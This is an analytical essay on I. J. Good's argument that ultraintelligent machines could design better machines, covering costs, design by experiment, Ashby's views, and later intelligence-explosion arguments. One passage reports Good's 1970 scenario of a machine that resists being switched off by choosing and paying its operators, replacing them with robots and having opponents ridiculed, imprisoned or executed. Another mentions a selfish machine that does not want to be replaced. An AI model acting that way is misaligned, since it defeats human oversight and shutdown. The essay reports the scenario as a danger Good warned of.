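| Possible value of an ultraintelligent machine | 1,000,000 | 280,000 trillion |
| Simulating every neuron in a brain | 0.36 | 100 billion |
| The most that people were likely to pay | 0.001 | 280 million |

At ten dollars each, the thousandth of a keynes that people were likely to pay would buy 28 million artificial neurons, less than 0.3 percent of the ten billion in the full simulation. Good added that even this much money might be hard to raise without first building the machine, but he thought a small chance of success could justify spending it. He valued the machine at a million keynes, so the project would break even with a one-in-a-billion chance of success. If the machine were worth only one keynes, the chance would have to be one in a thousand. Both calculations assume that success would be good for people, which Good did not take for granted.

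These are all prices for equipment. Good includes nothing for the designers' time, failed prototypes, or teaching the machine once it is built. I doubt these omissions are enough to show that he thought design was cheap.

 The allowance for a chance of failure suggests otherwise, since it concedes that money for parts would not guarantee a design that worked.

Good comes closest to putting a number on design when he says that money and complication "can be traded for ingenuity in design". He suggests that a well-designed machine with a billion components might be educated to ultraintelligence, and that a much more carelessly designed one with ten trillion might be equally good. Ingenuity would then reduce the number of components needed by a factor of ten thousand. This helps his argument, because a machine that designed better than people could get far more out of the same materials. But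 he offers the numbers only as an example, and they leave open whether a designer would find the better design by thinking or by trying many designs.

### Designing without understanding

Near the start of the monograph, Good says that people need to understand more about the brain, thought, or both to design an ultraintelligent machine. Yet much of his plan was a way to do without that understanding. In the 1959 lecture, he had said that one could hardly hope to imitate intelligence without knowing accurately what it is, but added that this was not "logically watertight", since people might copy the brain's structure without understanding it.

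Good also thought that designers could avoid some problems by using randomness. His example was Zatocoding, a way of indexing documents on punched cards. Each index term has its own pattern of holes, and a card carries the holes for all its terms. Designing the patterns so that no two combinations of terms look alike takes a lot of work. If the card has enough positions, the indexer can instead choose the patterns at random, and a search will only occasionally find a wrong card. Good argued that, in the same way, a large enough random network will contain every smaller network it will ever need, so nobody has to work out in advance which ones those are.

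Good left much of the machine's development to training. He expected a human instructor to teach the first machine much as one teaches a child, with demonstrations, rewards and punishments, and later by talking to it. In the monograph he proposes a rule for how the machine would learn. A connection that helps to make a neuron fire, or to stop it from firing, has a small chance of becoming one step stronger, and a connection that goes unused for long enough has a small chance of becoming one step weaker. The chances must be small because the connections would otherwise change too quickly for the machine to be useful. He thought a robot-like body would make the machine easier to teach. He did not estimate how long its education would take.

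The designers would choose the parts, the wiring and the learning rule, and the machine would acquire most of its abilities afterwards. They would not need a complete account of meaning, for example, because the network could learn to handle it. Good accepted that the designers might not understand what the machine did. He suggested in 1962 that people would tend to say a machine had made a "judgement" when its designers and programmers did not fully understand the logic of its decision. He expected training by reinforcement to produce such decisions.

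This makes it easier for people to build the first machine, but it creates a difficulty when that machine tries to design machines itself. If nobody knows why it works, the machine may not know either, because being intelligent does not by itself give it access to its own workings. In the lecture, Good recalled an exceptionally intelligent schoolfellow who was one of the school's best breast-stroke swimmers but could not put into words how he swam. An ultraintelligent machine might be similarly unable to explain how it thinks.

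In 1962 Good proposed teaching the machine "its own construction". Its makers could teach it the parts list, the wiring scheme and the learning rule, but if they had found the combination by trial and error, they could not explain why it had produced intelligence. At first the machine would know about as much as its makers, who had needed experiments to get further. It might find a theory that they had missed in the same facts, as one would expect of something far cleverer than they were. But Good does not argue for this, and the machine might need some facts that nobody had yet collected.

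Good mentions some advantages that would help a machine study itself. It could keep a complete record of its experiences, on photographic film or otherwise, with the accurate time of each. Its makers could also generate its wiring from pseudo-random numbers, which look random but can be reproduced exactly, so that every copy had the same starting state. Good valued this as an aid to checking. It would also let a machine change one parameter in one of two copies, train both in the same way and compare them. This would be a much cleaner experiment than anyone can do on people, but the machine would still be learning by experiment.

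In the lecture, Good describes a machine that improves without acting on the world. If it could detect that it had found a better way of classifying its experiences, it could reward itself and strengthen the procedure that found it. It would need a measure of what counts as better. Such measures existed for simple cases, where the things to be classified fell into clusters, but for more general cases Good relied on a preference for simple hypotheses. This machine improves what it has learned rather than the design its makers gave it. Good also says that understanding, when it is meant to represent nature, depends on "both thought and experiment".

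### Ashby's account of design as selection

Good's willingness to let randomness do some of the designing owed something to W. Ross Ashby, a British psychiatrist and pioneer of cybernetics, whose book *Design for a Brain* he cited in both the lecture and the monograph. Ashby had a general theory of how a machine could design better than the person who designed it. In *Design for an Intelligence Amplifier*, Ashby (1956) argued that ideas are easy to generate and that intelligence consists in selecting the right ones. His example was a trigonometric equation of thirteen symbols, which can be written as a string of 73 ones and zeros if each symbol could be any of fifty. He calculated that the molecules in a cubic centimetre of air, turning left and right as they collide, produce that string more than a hundred thousand times a second. They also produce every false equation of the same length,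 so the true ones still have to be selected.

Ashby argued that a designer can get more selection out of a machine than he puts in, by selecting the thing that will do the selecting. If a man chooses between two plumbers and tells his secretary to telephone one, he has picked one option out of two, and she then picks the right number out of 50,000 in the directory. Ashby had built a machine on this principle, the Homeostat. It had four connected units, each with a needle, and it changed its internal settings whenever the needles would not settle in the centre. It drew on about 300,000 combinations of settings from a table of random numbers and kept one that worked, though Ashby had not foreseen which one that would be.

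Ashby had defended the same idea in an earlier article, *Can a Mechanical Chess-Player Outplay its Designer?*, which the bibliography on ashby.info dates to 1952. Roger Conant reprinted it in a 1981 collection, and his introduction summarises Ashby's answer that a machine can show more design than its designer gave it if it can use information from its own experience. Its true designer is then the person who built it together with the environment that sends it information.

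This supports Good's claim that a machine could design something better than its makers could, but it suggests that the machine could not do so by thinking alone. In Ashby's account, the additional design comes from trials. The Homeostat tried settings on itself until its needles stayed in the centre. For social problems, Ashby imagined a machine connected to the real economy. It would reject one state of affairs after another, each of which people would presumably have to live through, until unemployment, crime and family incomes were within the limits its designers had set.

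Blind trials are also far too slow when there are many possibilities. A machine that tested a million of Ashby's thirteen-symbol strings every second would need nearly 400 million years to test them all. Someone who knows trigonometry can reject almost all of them without a test. In the same paper, Ashby discussed ways to reduce the number of combinations. Good's hopes for theory are relevant here because theory lets a designer reject bad designs before trying them, and an ultraintelligent machine would presumably be very good at theory. How many trials it would still need depends on how much of the relevant theory it could work out from what people already knew.

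Good said that machines "certainly need some design". He did not go as far as Ashby, who, according to Good, did not much care about a machine's initial structure as long as it had enough interconnected units. Donald Hebb's original theory of the brain, for example, had no inhibition. The psychologist P. M. Milner had pointed out that without it a group of active neurons would spread until it filled the whole cortex, leaving room for only one thought. Adding more neurons would not fix this; someone had to notice the fault. Milner could explain it by reasoning, but the paper that Good cited on the subject in 1959 reported tests of the theory on a large computer.

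### Whether machines would have to experiment too

Good discusses experiment in design only in relation to people designing the first machine. He might have thought that ultraintelligent machines would have the theory that people lacked, so they could skip most of the trials. Or he might have expected them to use the same method of successive approximation, but better. Both views are consistent with the premise that design is an intellectual activity.

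Simulation is an intermediate possibility. Good wanted the first ultraintelligent machine to have a large electronic computer "at its beck and call", so it could simulate a proposed successor without building one. This is still a form of testing, but it can be fast and needs no laboratory. Its usefulness would depend on how large a network the computer could handle, and Fairthorne's warning about small networks applies to machines as much as to people. Good expected the first ultraintelligent machine to need millions of units working in parallel, because he doubted that an ordinary computer could match the brain's powers of recall. If he was right, an ordinary computer might also be too slow to simulate that machine's successor at full size.

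The associate editor of the 1962 anthology raised a different doubt in his note to Good's essay. He suggested that human scientists might keep an advantage in some very difficult fields because they could get the right sort of clues from experiences that nobody could translate into machine language. Good did not answer this doubt in the monograph, and he did not say how later machines would find out whether their designs worked. Later critics have put more emphasis on the need for equipment and time.

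## Whether Good expected larger machines or new kinds of machine

Good described the first ultraintelligent machine in some detail, down to how its parts might signal to one another, but he said very little about the machines it would design. To tell whether he expected them to be bigger or to work in a new way, one has to piece together passing remarks he made over thirty years, including jokes and replies to other people.

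### The first machine

Good expected the first machine to combine an ordinary computer with a large network of artificial neurons. The computer would do the kinds of thinking that people had completely analysed, and the network would do the rest. In the 1959 lecture, he compared this division to the one between the conscious and unconscious minds. In the 1962 essay, he said that better programming was speeding up work on artificial intelligence even more than better computers were. But he thought programming might not be enough, and that people might have to build a machine structured like the brain. By the time of the monograph, he thought a vast neural network was the most likely choice, and he assumed one "for definiteness".

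The network would be "ultraparallel", meaning that a huge number of its parts would work at the same time. Good based this on a comparison with the brain. He expected computers to become about a million times faster than neurons, so one that did a single thing at a time might do the work of a million neurons. The human cortex has about five billion, which is five thousand times as many, without counting the thousands of connections on each neuron. But neurons are unreliable, so the brain may do much more work than a machine with reliable parts would need to do, and Good thought it "just possible" that a more conventional design would be enough.

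He also suggested connecting the machine's many parts by radio. Many of them could each contain a tiny transmitter and receiver, with a range much shorter than the machine. Two artificial neurons would be connected if they used the same or nearly the same frequency, and the closer the tuning, the stronger the connection. The machine would learn by improving the tuning of the filters in its receivers.

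Good wanted this parallel working mainly for memory. He estimated that nobody can learn more than ten million statements in a lifetime. Computers could already store that many, but they could not find the right one as easily as a person does. The machine would also need to be fluent in ordinary language, so that its instructor could teach it quickly and it could later teach the instructor. Good would have given it a multimillion-dollar information-retrieval installation as well as the ordinary computer, because the installation would add little to the total cost.

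In Good's subassembly theory of how such a network would think, small groups of neurons carry activity over from one thought to the next. Each neuron can belong to many groups and so serve many thoughts. In the 1959 lecture, Good cited an estimate that a simple idea lasts about a quarter of a second. He calculated that a signal could travel round a closed loop of neurons 100 or 200 times in that period, which might be enough to leave a permanent trace. In the abstract of the monograph, he claims that the theory explains "a variety of psychological effects".

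Even for the machine he had thought about most, Good did not know which features of the brain a designer had to copy. He called this "the 64-million dollar question" in the lecture and listed fifteen properties of the cortex that might or might not matter. Two of them are measures of size, the number of neurons and the number of connections between them. Most of the others concern how the cortex works or develops. For instance, neurons inhibit one another, the local wiring seems to be largely random, and people learn by building abstractions on simple beginnings.

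### Remarks about size

The best evidence that Good expected larger machines is a passage in his 1962 essay about progressing from a small lizard to a baby Newton. He wrote that the lizard is "handicapped by having a small brain", and he mentioned no new idea that the designers would need along the way. On this view, the hard part of the design comes at the start and the rest is mostly a matter of money. However, he was describing how people would work up to the first machine, and he may have thought differently about what came after it.

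Good had made a similar suggestion about lobsters in the lecture. He reported John Griffith's idea that people might simulate the nervous systems of animals with very few neurons. If 20 neurons were enough for an artificial lobster, Good said, then adding many less important ones might produce an improved lobster that could learn. The example is partly humorous, since he had just admitted that the thought of a large steel lobster wandering about Westchester County shook him. But it shows that he thought adding parts could give a machine an ability that the smaller version lacked altogether.

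Good's remark in the same lecture about a "critical size" for mechanical brains does not imply that he expected machines to improve by growing. He was talking about the minimum needed for a first machine to be useful, not about how later ones would improve. The mathematician John von Neumann had used the phrase in a 1949 lecture, which Muehlhauser quotes. Von Neumann said that automata below that size make others in a process that is "degenerative", while each one above it can make others that are more complex and more capable than itself. He was describing a property of complexity, and a machine can become more complex without gaining parts. If Good used the phrase in the same sense, his remark has little to do with the number of neurons. Good may not have had von Neumann in mind, since he cites him in the lecture only on how to get reliable behaviour from unreliable components.

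Good's clearest remark about a later machine is in his 1962 essay, where people ask the first one to design "a far more economical and larger machine". He expected the later machine to be larger, but if size were all that mattered, the owners could order more parts without an ultraintelligent designer. They would need one to make the parts cheaper or to get more out of each. Since Good expected the first machine to be very expensive, "economical" may be the more important adjective, because the savings would make a larger machine affordable.

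Good suggests growth in two other places. He considers a machine too selfish to want to replace itself with a much better one, and proposes letting it improve itself instead, "for example, by becoming larger". He also imagines that America and Russia each build a machine, and that the two machines meet at a summit conference, possibly by satellite, and decide to connect themselves into one. The result would be a larger machine that nobody had designed from the beginning. But Good presents this as a possible route to world government, and does not say that the combined machine would be any better at designing.

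In the monograph, Good guesses that ultraintelligence would cost only twice as much as ordinary human intelligence. This looks like a claim about size if the extra money buys more neurons. His simulated brain had ten billion, so twice the money would buy twenty billion. But Good later mentions a report that a whale's brain has about three times as many neurons as a human one, which would be thirty billion, and adds, "Perhaps some whales are ultraintelligent!"

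If whales are not ultraintelligent, then twenty billion neurons are not enough by themselves. Good had already noted in the lecture that the chimpanzee has almost as many cortical neurons as a human being, and the difference in intellect is far larger than the difference in number. So he had two examples suggesting that the arrangement of neurons matters at least as much as their number. He did not say what the second half of the money would buy. It could pay for faster components, a better layout or a longer period of trials as easily as for more neurons.

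His 1962 note on whether very large brains would be too hard to organise also counts against simple enlargement. He thought such a brain might become "mentally unbalanced", which would explain why genius is allied to madness, but he preferred to attribute the link to the maltreatment that both geniuses and madmen often suffer when young. Fairthorne's warning about small networks also gives reason to doubt that enlargement brings steady gains, because a design that works well at one size may need different settings, or a different design, at ten times that size.

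### Remarks about new principles

Good's best-known remark about later machines is in the second paragraph of the monograph, just after he says what he expects the first ultraintelligent machine to be like. He writes that ultraintelligent machines will design all the later ones, "and who am I to guess what principles they will devise?" He then says that people will probably make the first machine in their own image.

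The question lets Good avoid discussing later machines in a paper about the first one. He is admitting that he doesn't know the answer, and he could have done so even if he thought it quite possible that neural networks would remain the best design. Still, he assumes that the machines will devise principles of some kind, and he contrasts them with a first machine that resembles its makers. Someone who expected only bigger neural networks could easily have guessed the answer. The remark is therefore moderate evidence that he expected something new, but it doesn't indicate what the new principles would be or how often they would appear.

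Good takes the same attitude in his earlier essay, from 1962. He says that people need not work out how machines would communicate with one another, because the machines would suggest the method themselves. He then offers a guess, "Presumably the organisation would be hierarchical," which is a familiar arrangement that people already use for armies and large firms.

Good's claim that a machine could improve itself "out of all recognition, by acquiring new equipment" is less radical than it sounds. He was replying to the science fiction story about the machine that feared for its job. In 1962 he had answered the same difficulty by letting a selfish machine become larger, and the monograph replaces growth with "new equipment". He may have wanted a broader phrase, since a machine can acquire equipment of a kind it never had before. But the extra equipment he describes elsewhere in the monograph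 is the electronic computer and the information-retrieval installation, either of which would make the neural network more useful without changing how it works. "Out of all recognition" describes the amount of change, and a machine could change that much and still be the same kind of machine.

Some of Good's less familiar remarks are better evidence that he did not simply equate improvement with growth. Good (1951), in *Review of D. R. Hartree, Calculating Instruments and Machines*, treated programming as the decisive ability, and a machine could use that ability on itself without gaining any components. Eleven years later, Good considered that machine intelligence might have a ceiling, but added that the ceiling might exist only until specially bred human geniuses attacked the problem. If geniuses could remove it, the obstacle would be a missing idea, which more neurons of the same sort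 would not have supplied.

Good also had a theory of learning in which a system changes how it works. In the 1959 lecture, he said that an organisation with an aim learns if it uses experience to modify its procedure in a way that tends to improve it. The method of making these modifications is itself a procedure, which he called type II. Learning of type II improves that method, and so on for higher types. A chess player who drops a bad opening is learning in the basic sense, while one who finds a better way to study lost games is learning at type II. Good conjectured that successive layers of the cortex correspond to higher and higher types.

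A machine built on this plan could keep improving its ability to improve without getting larger. This is the closest Good came to saying how a machine might improve its own way of thinking. But he offers it as an account of how people already learn, and they have the same kind of brain throughout their lives, so the plan falls short of a new principle for building machines.

In the monograph Good also asks whether it would be ethical to dismantle an ultraintelligent machine when it becomes obsolete, since it might be able to feel pain. This suggests that he expected new machines to replace old ones, and not just a single machine that kept growing. It does not show whether he expected the new machines to work on new principles or to refine existing ones, because a machine can also become obsolete when a cheaper model of the same kind comes out.

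### An argument about "better"

Good wrote only that an ultraintelligent machine could design "even better machines". His argument does not depend on whether the better machines are new kinds of machine. The table gives two imaginary histories that both satisfy every step of the argument.

| Step | Larger machines of the same kind | A new kind of machine each time |
|---|---|---|
| The first machine designs a better one | It finds a way to halve the price of artificial neurons, and its successor has twice as many | It finds a way to represent meaning without neurons, and its successor works in that way |
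| The successor designs a better one still | It halves the price again | It finds a fault in the new method and replaces it with another |
| An explosion follows | Each halving brings a large gain in design ability and arrives sooner than the last | Each new method brings a large gain in design ability and arrives sooner than the last |

Whether the machines improve by getting larger or by using new methods, an intelligence explosion needs an assumption that Good did not argue for. In the first case, a machine with twice as many neurons has to be a much better designer, which whales and chimpanzees give some reason to doubt. In the second, better methods have to exist and the machines have to find them quickly. The machines could also grow for several generations, stop gaining from it, and then adopt a new method that makes growth worthwhile again.

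The most defensible reading is that Good had no settled view on whether to expect larger machines or new kinds of machine, and that his argument did not require one. Later definitions also leave this open. Muehlhauser and Salamon, for example, define an intelligence explosion by how capable the resulting systems are, without specifying what they are made of or how they work.

If later machines were larger versions of the first, the supply of parts and electricity would limit them, as would the problem of organising a very large brain. People who understood the first machine would have some chance of understanding the tenth. If each machine worked on a new principle, progress might depend on discoveries that nobody could schedule, and what people had learned about controlling the first machine might be useless for its successors. Good relies on a docile first machine for advice about control,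 but he does not say whether its advice would still apply to a machine built on other principles.

It can also be hard to tell a new principle from an improvement, as Good noticed with chess. He remarked that much of the imagination in chess can be reduced to routine, and that many ideas that require imagination from an amateur are routine for a master. A chess program might therefore seem imaginative to many observers, and even to its own programmer.

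His example from geometry shows how this can happen. The usual school proof that the base angles of an isosceles triangle are equal involves drawing an extra line. In the 1962 essay, Good described a program that found a proof without one. Call the triangle AOB, with OA equal to OB. The program compared the triangle with its mirror image, BOA. The two are congruent because OA = OB, OB = OA, and the angle at O is the same in both, so the angles at A and B are equal.

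Good said that some of the programs' proofs were better than those their programmers would have thought of, but also that programs had not yet produced much really original thought. Both can be true. Someone taught to draw the extra line might call the mirror-image proof a new idea, even though the program had applied the ordinary rules for congruent triangles to a case that people tend to overlook. If an ultraintelligent machine designed a successor in the same way, people might see a new principle in what was a routine step for the machine.

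### The papers of 1970 and 1982

Five years after the monograph, Good was more willing to guess. In *Some future social repercussions of computers* (Good, 1970), he used the history of computers and programs to predict their future. He divided computers into thirteen generations, eight of which had already arrived. Engineers at the time usually counted only three, based on vacuum tubes, transistors and integrated circuits, so Good must have used finer divisions or started counting from much earlier machines.

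A series of generations implies more than growth, but not necessarily new principles. The change from vacuum tubes to transistors made computers smaller, faster and more reliable, but a program could work the same way on either. In this report's terms, the change was a refinement of the computer, even though transistors and vacuum tubes rely on different physics. Thirteen generations could pass in this way without any change in how the machines think. Good's scheme does show that he thought the past was a guide to at least the next few steps, though his question about principles is less confident.

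In 1970 Good again suggested that an ultraintelligent machine would arrive within a few decades, and he proposed an association to deal with the dangers. Muehlhauser quotes a passage in which Good explains why people could not rely on switching the machine off. It could recommend its own operators, see that they were well paid, choose older men who were not worried about losing their jobs, and later replace them with robots. It could have its opponents ridiculed as "Ludditeniks", and if necessary imprisoned or executed. A cunning politician might follow the same plan, and Good himself says that people should watch the motivation of machines just as they should that of politicians. The danger he describes comes from ability and motive, and it would be the same whatever principles the machine worked on.

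In *Ethical Machines*, a 1982 paper that Muehlhauser also quotes, Good asked whether people have to solve the problems of philosophy before they can design an ethical machine. He wrote that after 2,500 years those problems were "nowhere near solution", and he did not rule out building an ultraintelligent machine first and then asking it to solve them. A machine that only thought as philosophers do, but faster, might not get much further, since they have already had so long. The proposal makes more sense if the machine can find approaches that people have missed. But Newton had new ideas with an ordinary human brain, and a machine could also have them without being a new kind of machine, so this passage too leaves the design of its successors open.

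### Extending a method and thinking faster

Chalmers later made the question more precise by calling a method of creating intelligent systems "extendible" if people can easily improve it to produce more intelligent ones. Having children creates human-level intelligence, but it is not obviously extendible, because parents cannot get cleverer children just by doing it better. Copying a brain in software is not obviously extendible either, because once the copy is accurate, greater accuracy only makes it more like the original. Chalmers expects programming, machine learning and artificial evolution to be extendible, since people can nearly always improve a program, a learning rule or the conditions of selection.

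Good needs this idea for the step from a machine about as intelligent as people to one that is more intelligent. That step requires only a better use of the method that has already worked, not a new principle. Good takes much the same view of the step in his guess about doubling the cost.

Good's own plan is only partly extendible. Designers can vary the parameters of a neural network with a learning rule, and they can add neurons to it. But in 1959 Good also said that people might copy the brain's structure without understanding it. If they succeeded, they would have a machine with human intelligence but would have little idea what to change. They could make the copy larger or run it faster and see whether it improved.

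Running the same machine faster raises Chalmers's distinction between an intelligence explosion and a speed explosion. Good treated speed as a substitute for size when he allowed that fast components might make a machine cheaper than his count of neurons implied. A machine that thought exactly as an able scientist does, but a million times faster, would do a year's thinking in about 32 seconds. It would easily outdo any human in the amount of work it produced, and perhaps in quality too, since it could check and revise everything many times over. Good's definition leaves open whether it would "far surpass" people at problems that no human could solve in any length of time.

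The computer scientist Marcus Hutter took up this problem in *Can Intelligence Explode?* (2012), a reply to Chalmers. Hutter imagines a society of minds living in a computer simulation. If faster hardware speeds up the minds and their surroundings equally, the inhabitants notice nothing. They have the same thoughts in the same order and solve the same problems in the same number of their own days. An outside observer sees them speed up, but they are no more intelligent. They could detect the change only by looking at something outside the simulation, which would seem to have slowed down.

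## The case that better thinking is enough to produce better machines

A fast-thinking designer of machines would find the outside world slow whenever it had to wait for an experiment, as Hutter's sped-up minds do when they look out of their simulation. Good's defenders can accept this, and can accept that design takes more than thought. They need only claim that thought is the input in shortest supply, and that a good enough thinker can manage with much less of the other inputs.

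### Returns on reinvested thought

The most detailed defence is *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (Yudkowsky, 2013), a report for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. Yudkowsky asks what returns a machine would get on "cognitive reinvestment", or using its thinking to get a larger, faster or better-designed mind, then thinking more with that mind. This is the quantitative question behind Chalmers's proportionality thesis.

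He illustrates it with the first nuclear reactor, built in Chicago in 1942. The reaction's growth depended on *k*, the average number of new neutrons that each neutron produced by causing fissions. At a *k* of 1.0006, the number of neutrons doubled every two minutes. The growth was this slow because 0.6 percent of the neutrons came out late, from the breakdown of fission products. Without these late neutrons, *k* would have been only 0.9946 and the reaction would have died away. If the neutrons released immediately had been enough to give a *k* of 1.0006, the number of neutrons would have doubled every tenth of a second.

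A machine that rewrites its own program can use the improvement at once, but one that needs a new chip factory has to wait years. Yudkowsky expects an intelligence explosion because he thinks a machine could get large enough gains from changes to its program alone. He contrasts this with a "fizzle", in which each gain takes exponentially more effort than the last, and with "combustion", in which machines speed up the whole economy but none of them pulls far ahead by improving itself.

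### The argument from human evolution

Yudkowsky's main evidence against a fizzle is the evolution of the human brain. Natural selection has no foresight, and it worked in much the same way throughout that evolution. If each improvement in intelligence had been ten times as hard as the one before, the later stages should have taken far longer than the earlier ones. But on his rough dates, it took 3.2 million years to get from *Australopithecus* to *Homo erectus* and 1.8 million to get from there to modern humans.

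He also argues from the energy that brains use. The human brain is about four times the size of a chimpanzee's and uses roughly 20 percent of the body's energy. If extra thinking had stopped being useful, brains would have shrunk to save energy as they became more efficient, because they could have done the same work with fewer neurons. Instead they grew, which suggests that better ways of thinking made additional neurons more worthwhile.

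A critic can reply that selection for intelligence may have become much stronger, which would hide the growing difficulty. Yudkowsky accepts that it probably did become stronger, but he argues that population genetics limits how much this can explain. A mutation that gives its bearers a reproductive advantage *s* has a probability of about 2*s* of spreading through the whole population. In a population of *N*, it takes this many generations:

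2 ln(N)/s

A mutation with a 3 percent reproductive advantage has a 6 percent chance of spreading through a population of half a million, and the spread takes 875 generations. If the advantage were a hundredth as large, the spread would take about 87,500 generations, or roughly two million years. So mutations cannot have become nearly useless while brains kept improving. But the advantage in this formula is reproductive, and a small gain in intelligence could lead to many more offspring if, for example, everyone wanted the cleverest mate. Yudkowsky allows for this but thinks finding diminishing returns in the evolutionary record requires a strained reading.

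The same improvements should be easier for engineers than they were for evolution, because engineers can plan. Evolution almost never produces a freely rotating wheel, since half a wheel is no use to an animal, but an engineer can imagine the whole wheel before building it. A machine could also use its discoveries to redesign itself, which people have never been able to do with their own brains.

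The argument gives good reason to think that evolution did not meet steeply diminishing returns on the way to human intelligence. It is much weaker evidence that thought can find the next improvements, because evolution found the earlier ones by testing organisms in the real world. Yudkowsky cites an estimate of 10<sup>30</sup> to 10<sup>40</sup> organisms before humans appeared. An engineer could presumably skip nearly all of those trials, but we can't tell from the fossil record how many would remain.

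The record also stops at human beings. Much of their advantage over chimpanzees may come from language, which let knowledge accumulate, and a species can acquire language only once. Yudkowsky grants that claims about one-time gains are hard to test, but he doubts that every such gain is in the past. He sees plenty of room for a better design, since most people cannot multiply two three-digit numbers in their heads.

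He cannot say when an explosion would start, or whether an AI project would gain more from cleverer researchers or from a thousand times as much computing power. He also admits he knows relatively little about how much a mind would gain from being made larger. But he thinks Good set the requirement too high, because a machine could start an explosion by being very good at computer science without surpassing people at everything else.

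Yudkowsky also answers the objection that a large group, rather than one person, would design the first machine. In 1999 the chess champion Garry Kasparov played a game over the internet against a team of more than 50,000 people, who chose their moves by vote, and won after four months. Yudkowsky took this as a sign that people combine their thinking badly, because they cannot copy a skill from one head to another as machines could. He later added that Kasparov had been reading the team's discussions, which makes the game weaker evidence.

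### Bostrom's formula

Bostrom put the question into a formula in *Superintelligence* (2014). In it, *I* is a system's intelligence, *O* is optimization power, meaning the effort that goes into improving the system, and *R* is recalcitrance, meaning how hard the system is to improve:

dI/dt = O/R

At first people supply most of the optimization power. Later the machine can supply its own. Suppose that the first machine has an intelligence of 1, that its designers supply one unit of optimization power a year, and that it takes ten units to raise intelligence by 1. If people do all the work, the machine gains 0.1 a year and takes 90 years to reach ten times its starting level. If the machine does the work and supplies optimization power equal to its own intelligence, the equation becomes:

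dI/dt = I/10

Growth is then exponential, and the machine reaches the same level in 23 years. The table gives the times for other assumptions about recalcitrance.

| Recalcitrance as intelligence rises | Years to tenfold if people do the work | Years if the machine does it |
|---|---|---|
| Falls in proportion (10/I) | 23 | 9 |
| Stays the same (10) | 90 | 23 |
| Rises in proportion (10I) | 495 | 90 |
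| Rises with the square (10I²) | 3,330 | 495 |

Handing the work to the machine helps in every case, but only the top two rows give exponential or faster growth. In the top row, the machine's intelligence becomes infinite after ten years, following the same kind of curve as the model Thorstad criticized. In the bottom row, the machine still improves itself, but more and more slowly.

The formula does not show which row is realistic. *Modeling intelligence as a project-specific factor of production*, an essay that uses Bostrom's terms, points to industries where costs fall as total production grows, which might suggest falling recalcitrance. But some of that fall comes from technical progress elsewhere, and people who keep optimizing a single system often get diminishing returns. In *Superintelligence 6 intelligence explosion kinetics*, an online discussion of Bostrom's book, one participant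 expected developers to use every improvement they could find on the way to human-level AI. The easy gains might then be gone by the time the machine took over the work.

Bostrom's formula has no separate term for equipment or waiting time, so both have to count as recalcitrance (*R*). Someone who thinks that experiments will hold machines back can accept the formula and say that *R* is high.

### Replies to particular bottlenecks

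In *Why an Intelligence Explosion is Probable* (Loosemore and Goertzel, 2012), the AI researchers Richard Loosemore and Ben Goertzel defended Good's argument against a list of possible bottlenecks, most of which came from the futurist Anders Sandberg. They start from a machine that understands its own design and can do research as well as a capable human, and ask whether anything would stop it from reaching 100 or 1,000 times human intelligence. The replies in the table are from an earlier version that appeared online as Loosemore (2011).

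| Possible bottleneck | Reply |
|---|---|
| Slow economic growth or too little investment | Companies and rival governments would pour money into a working machine whatever the state of the economy. |
| Slow experiments | Research lacks scientists more than it lacks speed, and more intelligence would find quicker experiments. |
| Software too complex to improve | The machine could leave its software alone and move to faster hardware. |
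| Too little hardware | A shortage would slow the early stages, but the machines would help to make more and better hardware. |
| Slow communication | Machines could work on separate parts of the problem, and signals inside a machine could be much faster than those in a brain. |
| The speed of light | Neurons are so slow that electronics could bring a thousandfold speedup first. |
| A need for quantum computing | There is no evidence that the brain depends on it, and if it did, the explosion would only be delayed. |

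The reply about experiments matters most for Good's premise. Loosemore and Goertzel observe that companies complain about the cost and shortage of research staff, not about the slowness of nature. They argue that it would be a strange coincidence if laboratories had run out of affordable scientists and reached the fastest possible experiments at the same time. If there were more scientists, some would invent faster methods. For example, a machine might replace the slow growth of a silicon crystal with a small, clever experiment that gave the same information.

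This makes it likely that experiments can get faster, but it does not show that laboratories have spare equipment. A sensible laboratory divides its money between scientists and equipment so that a little more spent on either would bring the same benefit, so it would not be surprising if both were scarce.

Yudkowsky makes a similar argument from laboratories that close overnight. Astronomers and particle physicists schedule every minute of their instruments' time, but in most other fields the equipment sits idle while the researchers sleep. He infers that the researchers' thinking limits progress in those fields. He is probably right about the current limit. But if a laboratory is open eight hours a day, researchers who never slept could use its equipment only three times as much. After that, they would have to find better experiments or buy more equipment.

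The replies also depend on one another. If software proves too complex, Loosemore and Goertzel rely on faster hardware, but they admit that developing it would require a laboratory and possibly slow experiments. A forum post with the same title criticized them for saying too little about software complexity. Some computational problems may have no efficient solution, in which case even a more intelligent machine could not find one.

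In a reply printed with Loosemore and Goertzel's chapter, the futurist Peter Bishop questioned their starting point. He argued that an intelligent neural network might not understand its own design. Good's partly random network faces the same difficulty. A machine that didn't understand its design would need to run the experiments that this understanding was supposed to make unnecessary.

### How thought can replace experiments

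A better designer can choose more informative experiments, and so needs fewer of them. Suppose one of a machine's 1,000 components is faulty, and a test can show whether the fault is in any group of components that the designer picks. Testing the components one at a time will take about 500 tests on average, but testing half of them, then half of the suspect half, and so on, will take at most ten. Without earlier evidence about where the fault is, no designer, however intelligent, could guarantee to find it in nine tests, because nine yes-or-no answers can distinguish only 512 possibilities.

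A better designer can also learn more from evidence that already exists. Yudkowsky suggests imagining a whole civilization in a locked box with a slow internet connection, drawing every possible inference from the data it has and planning how to get more. One of his examples is a machine that works out how proteins fold and then builds molecular machinery. In 2020 DeepMind's AlphaFold 2 predicted many protein structures about as accurately as laboratory experiments. It could replace new experiments only because it had learned from structures that laboratories had spent decades collecting, and it has not led to molecular factories. Neither fact refutes Yudkowsky, because he had a far more capable machine in mind.

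Simulation can replace other physical tests, as Good hoped, if the designer knows enough to make the simulation accurate. With software, the designer often does not need a simulation, because it can run the actual program. In chess, better programming has more than made up for a loss of computing power. On Yudkowsky's figures, the computer Deep Blue performed 11.8 billion operations a second when it played Kasparov, while a later program, Deep Rybka 3.0, was far stronger than Kasparov on 2.8 billion. Chess programmers do test their ideas, by having programs play one another, but the games are quick and need no new parts.

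The case for substitution is therefore strongest for programs and algorithms, and less clear for large AI systems, since a test may mean training a new system for months. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* replies that better algorithms have made experiments and training runs more efficient in the past, so they might keep making them faster. If a new method halves the computing power each experiment needs, researchers can run twice as many on the same chips.

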